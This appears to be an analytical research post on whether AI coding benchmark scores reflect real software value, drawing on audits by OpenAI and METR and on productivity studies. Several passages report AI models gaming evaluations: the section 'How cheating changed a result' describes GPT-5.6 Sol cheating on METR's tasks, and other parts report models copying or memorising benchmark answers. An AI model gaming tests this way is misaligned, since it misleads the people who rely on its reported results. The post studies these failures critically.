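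Epoch AI, a research institute, had been confident that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were flawed, but the 82 that OpenAI found already exceed that share.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number.

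If 82 problems are nearly impossible as written, a model without luck or inside knowledge can score at most about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. In one case, its written reasoning included an option that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and the later software version that introduced that option.

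The audit doesn't establish OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world ability. It shows that models have seen some of the problems, but not how many, or how much this raised each model's score. OpenAI also has interests on both sides. It created the Verified set, so the finding is embarrassing, but it competes with Anthropic, whose models held the top score for most of the benchmark's history.

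OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

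This figure is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the earlier 59.4 percent, though it assumes that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound. The engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the automated analysis, so their verdicts are fairly independent of it.

Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model at 80.3 percent passes 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, and perhaps more than 100. It could have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the tests could have been too weak. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, weak tests were the fault the engineers chose most often. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models,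 had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### From a correct solution to code a maintainer would accept

Code can solve a problem and still not be worth keeping, because it is hard to read or breaks something the tests don't cover. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 fixes for 95 of the problems. Five AI models wrote the fixes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68 percent, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time.

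On average the models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the problems, but the maintainers would have accepted their fixes for only about 21 percent. METR divides the second figure by 0.68 because the maintainers also rejected good human fixes. This narrows the gap from 35 percentage points to 24, with a standard error of 2.7.

The maintainers accepted about 37 percent of the fixes that had passed the tests, or 54 percent after METR's adjustment, which assumes that they never accept a bad fix. If they accepted 10 percent of bad fixes, the formula for calibrating a model judge would give (0.37 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 47 percent. Either way, roughly half of the passing fixes were not good enough to accept.

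Some features of the study favoured the AI. METR told the maintainers that the fixes had passed automated tests, which may have made them more lenient, and asked them not to object if a fix lacked its own tests. Other features worked against the AI. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems.

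The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style and some for breaking other code. They rejected others that had passed every test but didn't properly solve the problem. This last group is the evidence of weak tests that OpenAI's first audit was unlikely to find.

The two organisations' results on overly strict tests are harder to reconcile. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. If faulty tests often reject good work, we would expect them to have found more. But one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 percent, and a fix that fails a faulty test may also have real faults.

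The study also shows that the score is a poor way to compare models with similar results. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, passes rose from 51 to 60, while the share of fixes that maintainers would accept barely changed. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, passes rose by only three, but the code got better.

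It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the comparison includes only models that held the top score at release.

The problems were also small. The original human fixes in METR's sample changed 17 lines of code on average. An earlier METR study looked at changes averaging more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

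### From accepted code to released software

METR's maintainers had time to look at each fix, but real reviewers may not. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it. The company supplied data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

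By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their level in early 2025. The main estimate in He et al. is that AI use multiplied each developer's output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave average effects after adoption of only 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level.

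The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But a merged pull request in 2026 was weaker evidence than before that a person had found the code acceptable. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

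The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues point out that this measure misses incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and that their checks don't show the value of the added code.

The study also doesn't connect benchmark scores to output. He and colleagues tried to estimate whether pull requests increased after each of three major model releases. When they repeated the analysis with an invented release date in August 2025, the apparent effect was just as large, because the company's use of AI was rising so fast that any date would have looked like a turning point.

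Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from writing code to releasing software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The first tools only completed code as the developer typed, while later ones were agents that could write and edit it. The tools' effects mostly shrank from one stage of production to the next, and were far smaller for releases than for lines of code.

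| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | All tools together, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28× | (starting point) | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 1.51× | 1.54× | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.36× | 1.30× | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 1.11× | 1.19× | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.14× | 1.13× | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.10× | 1.09× | 1.3× |

The predictions come from a simple model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output rises to *x* times its old level and human effort stays the same, Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply that the next stage's output rises to

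(0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times its old level. However large *x* becomes, this can't exceed 1.59. Applied over all five steps, the formula predicts that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent, because people still have to check, combine and publish it. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and agents beat its predictions at most stages, probably because they help with more than writing code.

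The study wasn't randomised, and developers may adopt tools when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other was followed by a 23 percent increase, much less than the 109 percent for agents that work alongside the developer. The evidence on releases is weaker. The same agents raised releases by 20 percent on average, but the effect was 29 percent for Claude Code and close to zero for the other two products. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's users may be more sophisticated programmers.

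They also found that Claude Code's effect on commits grew sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. This is the closest either study comes to evidence that better models lead to more output. But He and colleagues' invented release date is a reason for caution, since the same developers may have been using the tool more by then.

### From released software to software people use

Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. If people wanted the additional apps, total use of new apps should have risen too. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same. Downloads of new Android apps were also stable, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer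 than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to look for apps than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Ratings and downloads are themselves proxies for value, and three months may be too short for users to find a good app. The app stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could be where AI helps most.

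### How cheating changed a result

Developers train and select models partly on their ability to complete tasks like those in the benchmarks, so it matters whether the scores still track useful software after that training and selection. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR uses different software tasks from SWE-bench, but it must also decide automatically what counts as success. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software.

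| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model's attempts at the same tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours roughly matches Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. R&D World quotes METR as saying that none of the figures is a robust measurement. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a few disputed attempts can change the estimate a lot.

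METR's usual rule is the best of the three if the goal is useful work, because a customer gains nothing from a program that only appears to do the job. But it can be too harsh on a model that cheated on a task it could have completed honestly, and it depends on METR noticing the cheating. The figures don't show why the model cheated, though training that rewards passing automated checks would encourage it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, but evidently allowed it to include an unflattering result.

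Some of the problems with coding scores come from this kind of pressure, and others were there from the start.

| Problem | Origin | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description leaves out | Never verified | Rewrite or remove the tests |
| Tests don't measure code quality | Never verified | Have maintainers review a sample |
| Nobody knows whether higher scores lead to more software that people use | Never verified | Run experiments that measure releases and use |
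| Models remember published fixes | Optimisation | Write new problems and keep them private |
| Models copy answers or break the rules | Optimisation | Inspect the attempts and block access to answers |
| Human reviewers look at less of the code | Optimisation of a later proxy | Set targets for review as well as output |

Remembered answers count as an optimisation effect only in a loose sense, because developers who train on public code may include the fixes without trying to raise the benchmark score. New private problems would prevent models from remembering the answers, but the tests for those problems could be just as faulty as the old ones.

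### The completed audit

| Link | Main evidence | Who produced it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests to correct solution | Engineers' reviews of problems; METR's maintainers | OpenAI, which also sells the models; METR | Level 2, with large known errors |
| Correct solution to acceptable code | Blind review of 296 fixes | METR, independently of the developers | Level 2, for small fixes and models up to 2025 |
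| Acceptable code to release | Studies of developers who adopted AI tools | University researchers, using data from Microsoft (which owns GitHub) and from the company that set the target | Level 2 for the amount of code, level 3 for benchmark scores |
| Release to use | Monthly totals from app stores | University researchers | Level 3, since more apps did not bring more use |
| Whole chain | No experiment that compares models with different scores | Nobody | Level 3 |

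The studies behind the last two links are large and careful, but they are about people who started using AI tools, not about models with higher scores. They therefore can't show how much another ten points on a benchmark would help.

The best argument for the scores is that they are cheap, repeatable and based on the same problems for every model. A faulty test that every model fails lowers all their scores without changing the order. Large differences in score also seem to reflect differences in usefulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of METR's 95 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, and maintainers would have accepted considerably more of the newer model's fixes. METR says that benchmarks contain useful information and doesn't advise against using them to compare models.

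*Ranking models.* The scores can separate models that are far apart, but not close ones, and only if someone runs them all with the same software and checks for cheating. With 500 problems and scores near 80 percent, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 5 points, or somewhat less because the models face the same problems. Remembered answers could add several more points, judging by the 31 almost impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved. A lead of less than about ten points on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence that one leading model is better than another. The best score rose 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

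For forecasting capability, the scores are one piece of evidence, and extending the curve isn't enough. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty problems can make progress seem to stall near 84 percent while models are still improving. On SWE-bench Pro, some of the rise from 23 to 80 percent came from broken tasks. Time horizons have no such ceiling, but they can depend heavily on the scoring rule, as the result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows. A forecaster should use new private problems, have maintainers review a random sample of the passing answers from each generation of models, and report the forecast under each reasonable way of scoring cheating.

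The link between coding scores and economic value has not been verified, so the scores alone are not a sound basis for estimating that value. In early 2025 the best models could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified, yet a randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI. Those tools are now old, and the later studies of GitHub and the software company found that developers produced more code with AI. We still lack an experiment that randomly assigns teams to a higher-scoring or a lower-scoring model, then counts what they release and how many people still use it a year later.
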